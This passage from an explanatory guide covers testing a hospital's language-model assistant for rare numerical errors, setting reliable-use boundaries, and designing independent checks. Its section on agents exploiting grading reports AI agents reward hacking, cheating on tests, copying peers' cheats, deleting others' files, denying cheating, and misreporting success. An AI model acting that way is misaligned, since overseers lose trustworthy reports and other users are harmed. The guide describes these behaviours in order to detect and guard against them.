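| Sugar and water in a drink | 0.295% | 0.074% | 0.020% |
| Fruit harvested in a year | 0.44% | 0.35% | 0.31% |

Voting removed most of the failures on the drink template, because they were random, but most of the failures on the fruit template remained. The figures for four votes somewhat overstate random error, because the researchers counted ties as failures and ties are more common with fewer votes.

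*Odds Law* (2026) applies the formula for template variants to voters. If the correlation between voters' errors is 0.1, even a thousand votes give a vote share only about as steady as ten independent votes would.

Reasoning mode may increase the correlation between errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using 74,944 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Five identical answers from a reasoning model are therefore weaker evidence of correctness than they seem. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), choosing the most common answer made small models less likely to be right on most of a set of hard science problems. The hospital's calculations are easier, so a wrong answer should less often be the most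 common one.

Having different models vote on an answer doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The questions were multiple-choice, which left few wrong answers to choose from, so models may agree on a wrong answer less often when the answer is a number they have to produce themselves.

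If the hospital tests the assistant with voting, it has to use the same number of votes in deployment and pay for each one.

### Measuring one failure in 100,000

Accuracies of 99.9% and 99.999% (which engineers call "five nines") look almost the same, but over a million requests they mean 1,000 failures and 10. That is a hundredfold difference, although Kim and colleagues call it an order of magnitude. A run of 300,000 ordinary tests could rule out a failure probability above 1 in 100,000, but measuring a probability of that size to within about 10% would take some 10 million.

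To find a more efficient way to test, the researchers took nine templates and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 questions from each. They tested three small models: the Qwen model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with little reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Failures clustered on particular values.

One template asks how many of a juggler's balls are blue golf balls. The fraction of golf balls that are blue can take 31 values, so each would account for about 3% of failures if the fraction made no difference. But 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when the fraction was 2/7. In one example, the juggler has 168 balls, half of them golf balls, and 2/7 of the 84 golf balls are blue. The correct answer is 24, but the model wrote 12.

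The other models had similar weak points. On the drink template, 86% of Qwen's failures came when the recipe's ratio included 1 cup of water, because the model unnecessarily converted the cup into 16 teaspoons. Most of Gemini's failures on the fruit template involved a field of 35 units, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

If a tester knows where failures cluster, it is more efficient to test those values heavily and then correct for having done so. Here is a small invented example. A template has one slot with ten equally likely fractions. The model fails on 1% of questions with 2/7 and never on the others, so its true failure rate is 0.1%. The tester doesn't know any of this and proceeds as follows:

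1. Draw 10,000 questions with all ten fractions equally likely. About 1,000 contain 2/7, and about 10 of those fail.
2. Look at which fractions appear in the failures. All of them contain 2/7, so move the probability of drawing 2/7 a tenth of the way from 10% towards 100%, which makes it 19%.
3. Repeat with the new probabilities. After ten rounds, the probability of drawing 2/7 is 69%.
4. Mix in 30% of the original distribution, so that the test keeps checking the other fractions. The probability of drawing 2/7 is now 51%.
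5. Draw 10,000 questions from this mixture. About 5,100 contain 2/7, and about 51 of those fail.
6. Multiply each failure by its original probability divided by its new one, which is 10% ÷ 51%, or 0.196. The 51 failures count as 10, and 10 ÷ 10,000 is 0.1%, the true rate.

The first three steps are the cross-entropy method, which learns which values to test more often. When failures involve several values, the method gives more weight to the values that the current distribution draws less often than the original does. The last step is importance weighting, which stops the extra tests of hard values from inflating the result. In the example, each batch from the mixture contains five times as many failures as an ordinary batch, so the estimate is more precise. Kim and colleagues also reuse the answers from the learning rounds in the final estimate.

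Their largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on the fruit template with 16 votes. With four votes, the saving on the same template was almost nothing, and no other combination of model and template saved more than a factor of about 17. The method helped least when failures were common and spread over many values. Voting helped by removing random failures, but it also multiplies the number of answers the model has to write. The researchers count a question with 16 votes as one inference, which doesn't affect the savings ratio but understates the total computation.

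The method found differences between the models that an ordinary score would not show. On a template about fish, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate with 16 votes, but Qwen's failure rate was 0.061% and gpt-oss-20b's was 0.025%.

The lowest failure rate the study measured was 0.017%, which is 17 times the rate allowed by the "five nines" in its title. In nine of the 27 combinations of model and template, the researchers found too few failures at the start to use the method, which has nothing to learn from until it finds one. For combinations with no failures, they give an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.00053% at 99% confidence. That limit assumes a million independent draws, but the draws reused stored answers to about 100,000 questions, so the true limit is probably higher.

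They also checked their intervals against a billion simulated draws, a reference a hospital would not have, and reported savings only where the intervals were accurate. All the evidence comes from small models and school problems with a known range of inputs, but a free-text patient note has no list of slots to adjust.

Another method estimates how often a model gives rare answers to a single fixed question. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers at once, regularly copy the unfinished ones that seem likely to end in failure, and drop some of the others. Each copy gets a smaller weight, so the final estimate remains correct on average. They used the method for unsafe text rather than arithmetic, and it requires data on the model's internal activity, which a hospital that rents its model usually can't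 see.

If the hospital already suspects a weak point, it can use importance weighting without the learning rounds. For example, only 0.1% of its requests give weights in pounds, but the tester could use pounds in 5,000 of 10,000 questions. Each failure on those questions would then count as 0.1% ÷ 50%, or 0.002 of a failure. If the assistant failed 2,000 of them, they would count as 4 failures and add 4 ÷ 10,000, or 0.04%, to the overall failure rate. If no template includes a patient weighed in stones, a British unit of 14 pounds, the estimate will leave out any errors on those patients.

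## Marking out where the system may be relied on

An overall failure rate averages requests the assistant handles almost perfectly with requests it often gets wrong. In the earlier example, the assistant met its 0.1% limit overall while failing on 40% of patients weighed in pounds. The hospital can mark out a region of reliable use instead of accepting or rejecting the whole assistant. This region is the set of inputs for which tests support a stated upper limit on the failure probability.

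Marking out where a system may be relied on works only if its failures are concentrated on inputs that someone can recognise. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* points out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. If an agent fails on different tasks each time, users cannot avoid its failures by restricting which tasks they give it, as they could with an agent that always fails the same ones.

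### Features known before the answer

The tester starts by splitting the results by features of the request. For the hospital, these might be the task, the number of digits, the number of notes, the unit of the weight, and whether the calculator is available. Each feature has to be known before the assistant answers, because the software uses it to decide whether to pass the request on. A feature such as "the assistant misread the weight" would separate right answers from wrong ones well, but applying it requires already knowing the correct weight.

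The software also has to detect the feature. If a chart gives a weight of 132 with no unit, the patient could weigh 132 kg or 132 pounds. Defining the region as "weights recorded in kilograms" is therefore safer than defining it as "all weights except those in pounds". The first definition excludes weights with no unit, as well as weights in units nobody anticipated, such as stones.

Splitting the results quickly increases the number of tests needed. Four features with three levels each make 81 combinations, so at 3,000 tests per combination, the hospital would need 243,000 tests. The tester should split the results by the few features that changed the error rate most in earlier tests and combine the results across the rest. But a combined group's failure rate holds only while the mix of requests in the group stays the same.

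For features such as length, the region shouldn't extend past the largest value tested. The tester should also try values in between, because accuracy doesn't always fall steadily, as GPT-5's results on long sums showed.

### Finding the boundary and testing it again

Suppose the hospital wants to know how many of a patient's notes the assistant can read before its count of adverse events becomes unreliable. A nurse will check each count, so the hospital accepts a failure probability of up to 1% before the check. Here are some invented results for 500 sets of notes of each length:

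| Notes in the set | Wrong counts in 500 | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 11–20 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 21–40 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 41–80 | 19 | 5.5% |

The tester put the apparent boundary at 20 notes because the results looked good up to that point, which makes the assistant look better than it is. Suppose an assistant fails on 1% of sets, whatever their length. If the tester works up from short sets and draws the line just before the first failure, every test inside the line will have passed, even though only chance determined where the line fell.

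Searching through many groups has the same effect. Suppose an assistant's failure probability is just over 0.1% in each of 20 groups. Each group has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 3,000 tests, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one group will look safe (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The tester should therefore write down the boundary, generate fresh items inside it, and judge the region by those results alone. A group that passed by luck has only a 5% chance of doing so again. The fresh items should include plenty of sets with 18 to 20 notes, because an average over all the short sets could hide a rise in errors near the boundary. If the region fails, the tester can move the boundary, but must then generate fresh items again.

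Each extra group that passes also raises the chance that at least one of them passed by luck. To be 95% confident about ten groups together, the hospital would need about 5,300 tests without a failure in each group, instead of 3,000.

### A map for the hospital assistant

The table below shows a possible result for the hospital. All the figures are invented, and the upper limits assume independent test items. The hospital requires that at most 0.1% of the answers doctors act on are wrong. If a check catches 90% of errors, up to 1% of the assistant's answers can be wrong before the check, so groups with an upper limit between 0.1% and 1% get "use with a check". The hospital could plant errors to test whether the check catches that many.

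| Request | Wrong answers on fresh items | Upper limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function: one weight in kg, calculator available | 1 in 6,000 | 0.08% | Use |
| Kidney function: two weights disagree | 12 in 3,000 | 0.65% | Use with a check (pharmacist confirms the weight) |
| Kidney function: weight in pounds | 41 in 100 | 50% | Do not use |
| Kidney function: calculator unavailable | 9 in 1,000 | 1.6% | Do not use |
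| Kidney function: creatinine changing quickly | None run, because the formula itself misleads | None | Do not use |
| Probability of disease: one test, all figures supplied | 0 in 4,000 | 0.07% | Use |
| Probability of disease: two tests that may share a cause | 14 in 500 | 4.3% | Do not use |
| Adverse events: one patient, up to 20 notes | 3 in 2,000 | 0.39% | Use with a check (nurse compares the linked notes) |
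| Adverse events: whole ward, about 1,000 notes | 31 in 40 | 88% | Do not use |

Excluding a group takes far fewer tests than including one. Testing the assistant on 100 patients weighed in pounds is plenty to show that it fails on them, but if it had got all 100 right, its failure probability could still have been 3%.

The nurse's check on single patients helps only if the three wrong counts came from duplicates or false events, because the linked notes don't show events that the assistant missed.

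The region doesn't automatically extend to totals calculated from answers inside it. If ordinary software adds up the assistant's counts for 300 patients on a ward, and the assistant gets 0.15% of them wrong, as in the fresh tests, there is a 36% chance that at least one count is wrong before the nurse's check. The total may then be wrong too.

### Human intuition about difficulty

Doctors and nurses will usually judge where the boundary lies by what they find difficult themselves, which works fairly well for colleagues but less well for language models. People learn skills in roughly the same order, so someone who can solve equations can almost certainly count 40 falls. Language models don't learn in that order, and their difficulties depend on things people rarely notice, such as how a number splits into tokens.

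*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four similar ones. The best five models got 96–98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get a whole family right.

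Most of that drop is expected with four chances to fail, since 0.97⁴ is 88.5%. The researchers also chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the scores don't show how often models fail on easy tasks in general. And 73% of the wrong answers involved seeing images, which the hospital assistant may never have to do. Still, the study found failures in tasks that almost anyone would place well inside the boundary.

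Difficulty ratings are not much better than intuition at predicting how consistent a model will be. Rabanser and colleagues tested models on tasks at three levels of difficulty, from simple lookups to work with several tools. As the tasks got harder, some models became more consistent and others less.

Staff are still a good source of ideas about what to test. The tester could ask pharmacists to predict the error rate for each group before the tests begin. If a group's error rate is much higher than they predicted, that group and others like it probably need closer study.

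### Using the assistant's confidence as a filter

Even inside the region, a few answers will be wrong, and the features of the request won't show which ones. The assistant's confidence in its answers may help identify them. The simplest way to measure that confidence is to ask the assistant, after each answer, how likely the answer is to be correct. This likelihood is separate from any probability in the answer itself. For example, the assistant might say that a patient has a 9.2% chance of having a disease, and give a 99% chance that it calculated the 9.2% correctly.

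Besides calibration, which here means that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right, a filter needs discrimination: right answers should tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. (The Brier score reflects both.)

To measure discrimination, the tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one and calculates the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 99%, 95% and 80%, and two wrong answers have 90% and 60%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the score is 0.83. Random confidences would score about 0.5.

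As in disease forecasting, calibration alone is of little use here. An assistant that is right 96% of the time and always gives 96% confidence is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. Badly calibrated confidence can still be useful for filtering answers. If an assistant gave 70% for every right answer and 60% for every wrong one, the hospital could remove every error by withholding answers below 65%.

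### The trade between errors and coverage

Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers and 40 are wrong, an error rate of 4%. The hospital withholds the 200 answers with the lowest confidence, which include 30 of the errors. That leaves 10 errors in 800 answers, or 1.25%. Withholding 200 answers at random would have removed only about 8 errors and left the error rate at about 4%.

The improvement has a price, because 170 of the 200 withheld answers were right. Coverage, the share of requests that get an answer, has fallen to 80%, and a pharmacist has to do the other 20% by hand. At 200 calculations a day, that is 40. This invented table extends the example to other cut-offs:

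| Answers withheld | Errors left | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4% | 0 |
| 100 | 18 in 900 | 2% | 78 |
| 200 | 10 in 800 | 1.25% | 170 |
| 400 | 4 in 600 | 0.67% | 364 |
| 600 | 2 in 400 | 0.5% | 562 |

Withholding the first 100 answers removes 22 errors, but going from 400 to 600 withheld answers removes only 2. The assistant gave high confidence to the remaining wrong answers, so withholding more greatly reduces coverage and removes few errors. No cut-off in the table comes near the hospital's limit of 0.1%.

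Because requests arrive one at a time, the hospital can't wait to see which 200 in 1,000 have the lowest confidence. It needs a fixed cut-off, such as 85%. If it chooses the cut-off by looking at the results, it needs to test it on fresh items, as with any other boundary. Even if the cut-off had been fixed in advance, 10 errors in 800 answers would be compatible with a true error rate as high as 2.1%.

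The hospital could also set the cut-off by cost. Assuming that the pharmacist's answer would be right, withholding an answer is worthwhile if

1 − confidence > cost of doing the calculation by hand ÷ cost of a wrong answer.

If a calculation by hand costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $500 on average, the hospital should withhold any answer with confidence below 99%. This rule depends on good calibration. If answers with a stated confidence of 99% are right only 95% of the time, they produce five times as many errors as the rule assumes.

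This kind of filter can't replace the boundary, because an assistant can be highly confident and wrong. If it treats a weight of 132 pounds as 132 kilograms and does the rest of the calculation correctly, nothing in its work will look doubtful. The tester should therefore measure discrimination separately for each group in the table.

### Twelve measures of reliability

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues tested whether AI agents' confidence separates success from failure, along with other aspects of reliability. The agents rated their own confidence after finishing each task. The study's 12 measures fall into four groups:

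| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and need similar time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool faults, after changes in data format, and after rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

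The latest version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general tasks, such as searching the web and working with files, and 26 customer service tasks. They did each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions five ways, changed the data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

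Over those two years, reliability improved less than accuracy, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and hardly any on the general ones. The researchers calculated overall reliability as the equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They left out safety because an average can hide rare disasters. By their formula, an agent that caused the most serious kind of harm in 1% of tasks would still score 0.99 out of 1 for safety.

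The measures may account for part of the gap. Most models already scored close to the maximum for coping with tool faults and new data formats, so those scores had little room to rise. Rewording caused more trouble, and the effect varied greatly between models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

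The confidence results are the most relevant to a filter. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer service tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. A hospital that upgrades its model might therefore estimate more accurately how many answers are wrong but be no better at identifying which ones.

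Errors in an answer key can distort these results. The researchers dropped 24 of the customer service test's original 50 tasks because they contained errors. Predictability improved the most on the corrected test. When the key is wrong, an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident.

The study's evidence is narrow for such a broad conclusion. It used only two sets of tasks, with one version of the agent software for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. It also ended before the models of autumn 2026 came out. The hospital can use the study's measures, but it needs its own results.

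### Guessing on factual questions

A model can also decline to answer without an outside filter, and models differ greatly in how often they do so. *AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that does not penalize a model for declining. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1, replacing questions that had become too easy or were already public.

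The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is a share of the questions the model did not get right, so 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

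The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. For some models, the published figures are enough to work out roughly what happens to 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
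| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest rate in the table but gives fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5. It gets all but 21 questions right, and the 21 it guesses or declines are probably the hardest. Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer than half as many wrong answers as Fable, but also 21 fewer right ones.

The best model for a task depends on how much harm an error would do. If a wrong answer cancels out one right answer, as in the net score, Fable comes first with 67. If it cancels out five, Argon comes first with 38, followed by Carbon with 33 and Fable with 19 (79 − 5 × 12). A hospital would usually weight errors heavily, so it might prefer a model that declines half the questions.

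The rate of guessing also depends on the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. If the hospital changes the setting, it should measure the assistant's rate again.

These figures are only indirect evidence about numerical work, because the test measures recall of facts. A model may be able to recognise that it doesn't know a fact before it starts to answer. A missed carry happens during the calculation, so a model that declines obscure questions could still confidently report a wrong sum. Models can also decline numerical tasks too often, as when GPT-5.2 refused most of OOLONG's longest counting tasks.

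The closest parallel in the hospital is a chart that is missing the patient's weight. A model that guesses facts may be more likely to make up a weight, but the hospital's paired tests with missing facts measure that directly.

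## What a passed test does not show, and how to decide on deployment

The hospital now knows which requests its assistant handled reliably in testing. Those results come from one version of the assistant answering one set of questions, but the hospital needs to know how the assistant will perform on the wards next year.

### What can change after the test

A program's failure rate depends on the inputs it receives. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody then knew how to use results from one setting to predict reliability in another. The hospital should therefore compare the mix of real requests with the mix in the test each month. Its software should send a pharmacist any request that fits none of the tested groups.

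The provider can also change the model, although requesting a dated version delays this until the provider retires that version. An update that corrects one kind of error can introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a program. They cite evidence that in some large programs, after many rounds of fixes, the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. The hospital should keep the old version until the new one passes the tests. Staff should also keep up their ability to do the calculations by hand, in case the provider retires the old version before then.

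Users may start using the answers for new purposes. Suppose the hospital tested the assistant's counts of adverse events for finding patients who came to harm, and a manager starts using them to rank wards. If the assistant wrongly flags 2% of ordinary notes, a ward with 2,000 notes gets about 40 false events and a ward with 1,000 notes gets about 20, so wards that write more notes will look more dangerous. The display can state what the count is for, and someone should regularly read a sample of requests to see how people are using the assistant.

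A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which is another reason to check its answers in real use.

### Agents that exploit the grading

An AI agent can sometimes pass a test by exploiting how the test works instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In December 2026 the tracker showed reward hacking in 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes the 25 scenarios in 11 environments used for testing. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

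These rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios and would differ in a hospital. Instructions can matter a great deal. Vaid (2026) tested six leading models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* and found that 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that passing the visible tests was enough. Most agents that saw a teammate's cheat copied it, even when it was labeled as having failed review. If the hospital divides its notes among many agents, it should keep rejected work out of their shared records.

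An agent may also use information during a test that it would not have in practice, which NIST calls solution contamination. For example, a test chart might contain the dose the pharmacist chose, and the assistant could copy it without calculating anything. The tester should remove such clues and read a sample of full transcripts, including some from tests the assistant passed.

Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading its transcripts. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. The institute therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results about what models can do.

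Similar behaviour occurs outside tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in about 2%. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. The hospital assistant might similarly report that it had read every note when it had skipped some, which is another reason to compare the number of labels with the number of notes.

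### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Even realistic, honestly run tests have a limit. Engineers described it in the early 1990s in work on aircraft software, which must fail extremely rarely.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

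Correcting each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because frequent faults appear first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure less than quadrupled. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

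Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a failure-free test shows about the future. Suppose a system fails at random at a constant but unknown rate λ. Its chance of running for a time t without a failure is e^(−λt). If all rates seem equally plausible before the test, then after a failure-free period t₀ the plausibility of each rate is proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging over all the rates gives

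chance of a further failure-free period t = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, as in the earlier example of 3,000 tests. If the hospital used the assistant for a year without a dangerous error, and knew nothing else about it, there would be a 50% chance of another year without one and a 9% chance (1 ÷ 11) of ten more.

Other evidence can raise this chance. If what the hospital knows about the design is worth as much as a failure-free period b, the chance becomes (b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t). If engineers want an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000 hours, b has to be 999,000 hours, so nearly all their confidence must come from something other than the test. A different starting assumption would change the figures, but the test would still fall far short of providing that confidence.

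### How far the limit applies to a hospital

Butler and Finelli mention an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system with the same target received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because aircraft controls receive several inputs a second.

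The hospital assistant is much closer to the exception. It gets about one kidney calculation every seven minutes, and at that pace the 875,000 tests for dangerous errors would take 12 years. But the hospital can run many tests at once. If it runs 100 at a time and each answer takes five seconds, the tests would take about 12 hours.

The hospital then needs an answer key with 875,000 reliable entries, and enough different templates to keep the questions independent. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made a similar point when they returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long tests possible, so doubts about the test software and the answer key had become more important. If 1 in 100,000 entries in the key were wrong, the test would contain about 9 wrong entries, while an assistant exactly at the limit would make only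 about 3 dangerous errors.

They also denied setting a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000, on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. A simple device that shuts down a reactor might need only a few lines of code, which engineers can examine far more thoroughly than air traffic control software.

### Designing a system that is easier to check

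If testing can't demonstrate a very low failure rate, the hospital can avoid depending on one. *Design for Validation*, a paper on aircraft electronics, recommends building systems whose reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. Littlewood and Strigini suggest putting the most safety-critical functions into separate, simple parts. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

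The hospital could have ordinary software recalculate each clearance from the patient's values in the database and block any figure that differs. Suppose it plants 300 dangerous errors and the software blocks them all. By the rule of three, the software misses at most about 1% of errors like those. If the hospital will accept one dangerous error in ten years, the permitted probability for the assistant is now

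0.1 ÷ (73,000 × 0.01) = 1 in 7,300,

even if pharmacists catch none of the errors that remain. About 22,000 tests without a dangerous error would support that limit, instead of 875,000.

If someone entered 132 pounds as 132 kilograms, this check will miss the error, because the software and the assistant will both use the wrong weight and their results will match. The planted errors need to include cases like this, and the hospital needs a separate rule to catch them, such as the flag for doubled weights.

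If every value is in the database, the hospital may not need a language model for this job. The assistant is more useful when a value appears only in a doctor's free-text note, but then the software can only recalculate from the value the assistant extracted, so a person has to confirm that value against the note.

### Why a second model is not an independent check

Having another language model review the assistant's work is cheaper than paying a pharmacist to do it. If each model gets 1% of answers wrong, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 answer in 10,000. But if the second model also gets half of the assistant's errors wrong, both will be wrong on 1 in 200.

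Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 separately written versions of one program. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too, even if the programmers worked separately.

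Language models also share errors. In *Taxi*, Dar (2026) analysed how four AI agents judged 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in software. All four were wrong on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 if each had made errors independently at its own rate. Almost half of the 574 came from one software project whose answer key looked doubtful. Without that project, all four were wrong on 309 warnings, still nearly five times the roughly 65 expected by chance. Some of the remaining answers in the key may also be wrong, and some warnings may be harder for everyone. Whatever the cause, a reviewer that fails on the same difficult cases is not much help to the hospital.

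In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The formula for template variants gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), so the nine models are worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

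Choosing better models may not reduce the errors they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models and a different kind of model, built to choose between fixed options, graded the same work. The language models repeated nearly all of the other model's confident errors.

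None of these studies tested arithmetic, but deciding whether a nurse's note describes a fall is similar to the judgements they did test. A second model can still be useful for flagging errors. If the two models disagree about a note, at least one is wrong, and a nurse can read the note. In the test of Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was right far less often. When the models agree, nobody gets a warning, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to find.

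### Recalculation, verified code and human review

The hospital has better checks for the kidney calculation, and each misses different errors:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Second language model | Random slips | Mistakes on cases that are hard for both models |
| Recalculation from the database | Wrong arithmetic, misread values and copying errors | Wrong values in the database, or the wrong formula |
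| Verified calculator | Nothing after the event, but prevents errors in the calculation | Wrong inputs, or a wrong specification |
| Pharmacist | Some errors of every kind, such as a weight that doesn't fit the patient | Plausible errors, especially if errors are rare |

Formally verified code comes with a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that the program meets its specification for every allowed input. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that the proof may contain an error, and that it applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real world. Better tools reduce the first problem but not the second. A proof that a program applies the Cockcroft–Gault formula correctly wouldn't reveal that the database sends it weights in pounds instead of kilograms. In 2011 they wrote that tools had improved, but nobody was collecting figures on how often a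 "proved" property later turned out to be false.

This calculator barely needs a proof, because it is simple enough to test on every input it accepts. With ages from 18 to 100, two sexes, weights from 30.0 to 200.0 kg and creatinine from 0.40 to 8.00, there are about 215 million possible inputs. A computer can compare two separately written programs on all of them in minutes, and the calculator can reject anything outside those ranges. Nobody can do the same for a language model that reads free text, because the possible notes can't all be listed.

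Human review is the most flexible check, but it can miss a large share of errors. In the answer key for the database test BIRD, the latest round of expert corrections fixed only 31% of the errors that Zhou and colleagues had found. The experts may not have examined every question, and a pharmacist checking a familiar formula may do much better, so the hospital has to measure what share of errors its own reviewers miss.

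If pharmacists catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 50% to 69%. The test should resemble normal work, because people look harder when they expect many errors. If only one figure in 100 contains a planted error, planting 100 errors would take 50 days at 200 figures a day, and someone has to intercept each one before it can affect a patient. Pharmacists will probably catch more errors if they work out the dose before they see the assistant's figure, though the assistant then saves them less time.

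### Release, restrict or reject

The hospital can decide group by group:

1. Confirm that the test was sound. The final items were new, the system did not change during testing, experts checked the key, and someone read a sample of transcripts. If any of this is untrue, repeat the test.
2. Compare the upper limit on each group's failure probability with the permitted one, for errors of all kinds and for dangerous errors. If the group meets both limits, release it.
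3. If it doesn't, look for a check with a measured catch rate high enough to make up the difference. If there is one, release the group with that check.
4. Otherwise, restrict the assistant so that the software sends those requests to a person.
5. If the software can't recognise the requests it has to exclude, or the checks take more work than the assistant saves, reject the assistant for that job.

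Kidney calculations show why the second step needs both limits. For patients with one weight in kilograms, 6,000 tests were enough to show that the assistant met the limit for all errors, but far too few to show that it met the limit of 1 in 292,000 for dangerous errors. The hospital therefore needs both the automatic recalculation and about 22,000 tests, or it has to exclude the drugs for which a wrong dose is most dangerous.

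| Job | Decision |
|---|---|
| Kidney function, one weight in kg, all values in the database | Release with automatic recalculation |
| Kidney function, two weights disagree | Release with two checks: a pharmacist confirms the weight, then the software recalculates |
| Kidney function, weight in pounds or creatinine changing quickly | Restrict: send to a pharmacist |
| Probability of disease, one test, all figures supplied | Release, provided a wrong probability alone can't change treatment |
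| Probability of disease, two tests that may share a cause | Restrict: send to a specialist |
| Adverse events, one patient, up to 20 notes | Release with a check: a nurse reads the linked notes and a sample of the others |
| Adverse events, a whole ward's notes at once | Reject |

### Trial running

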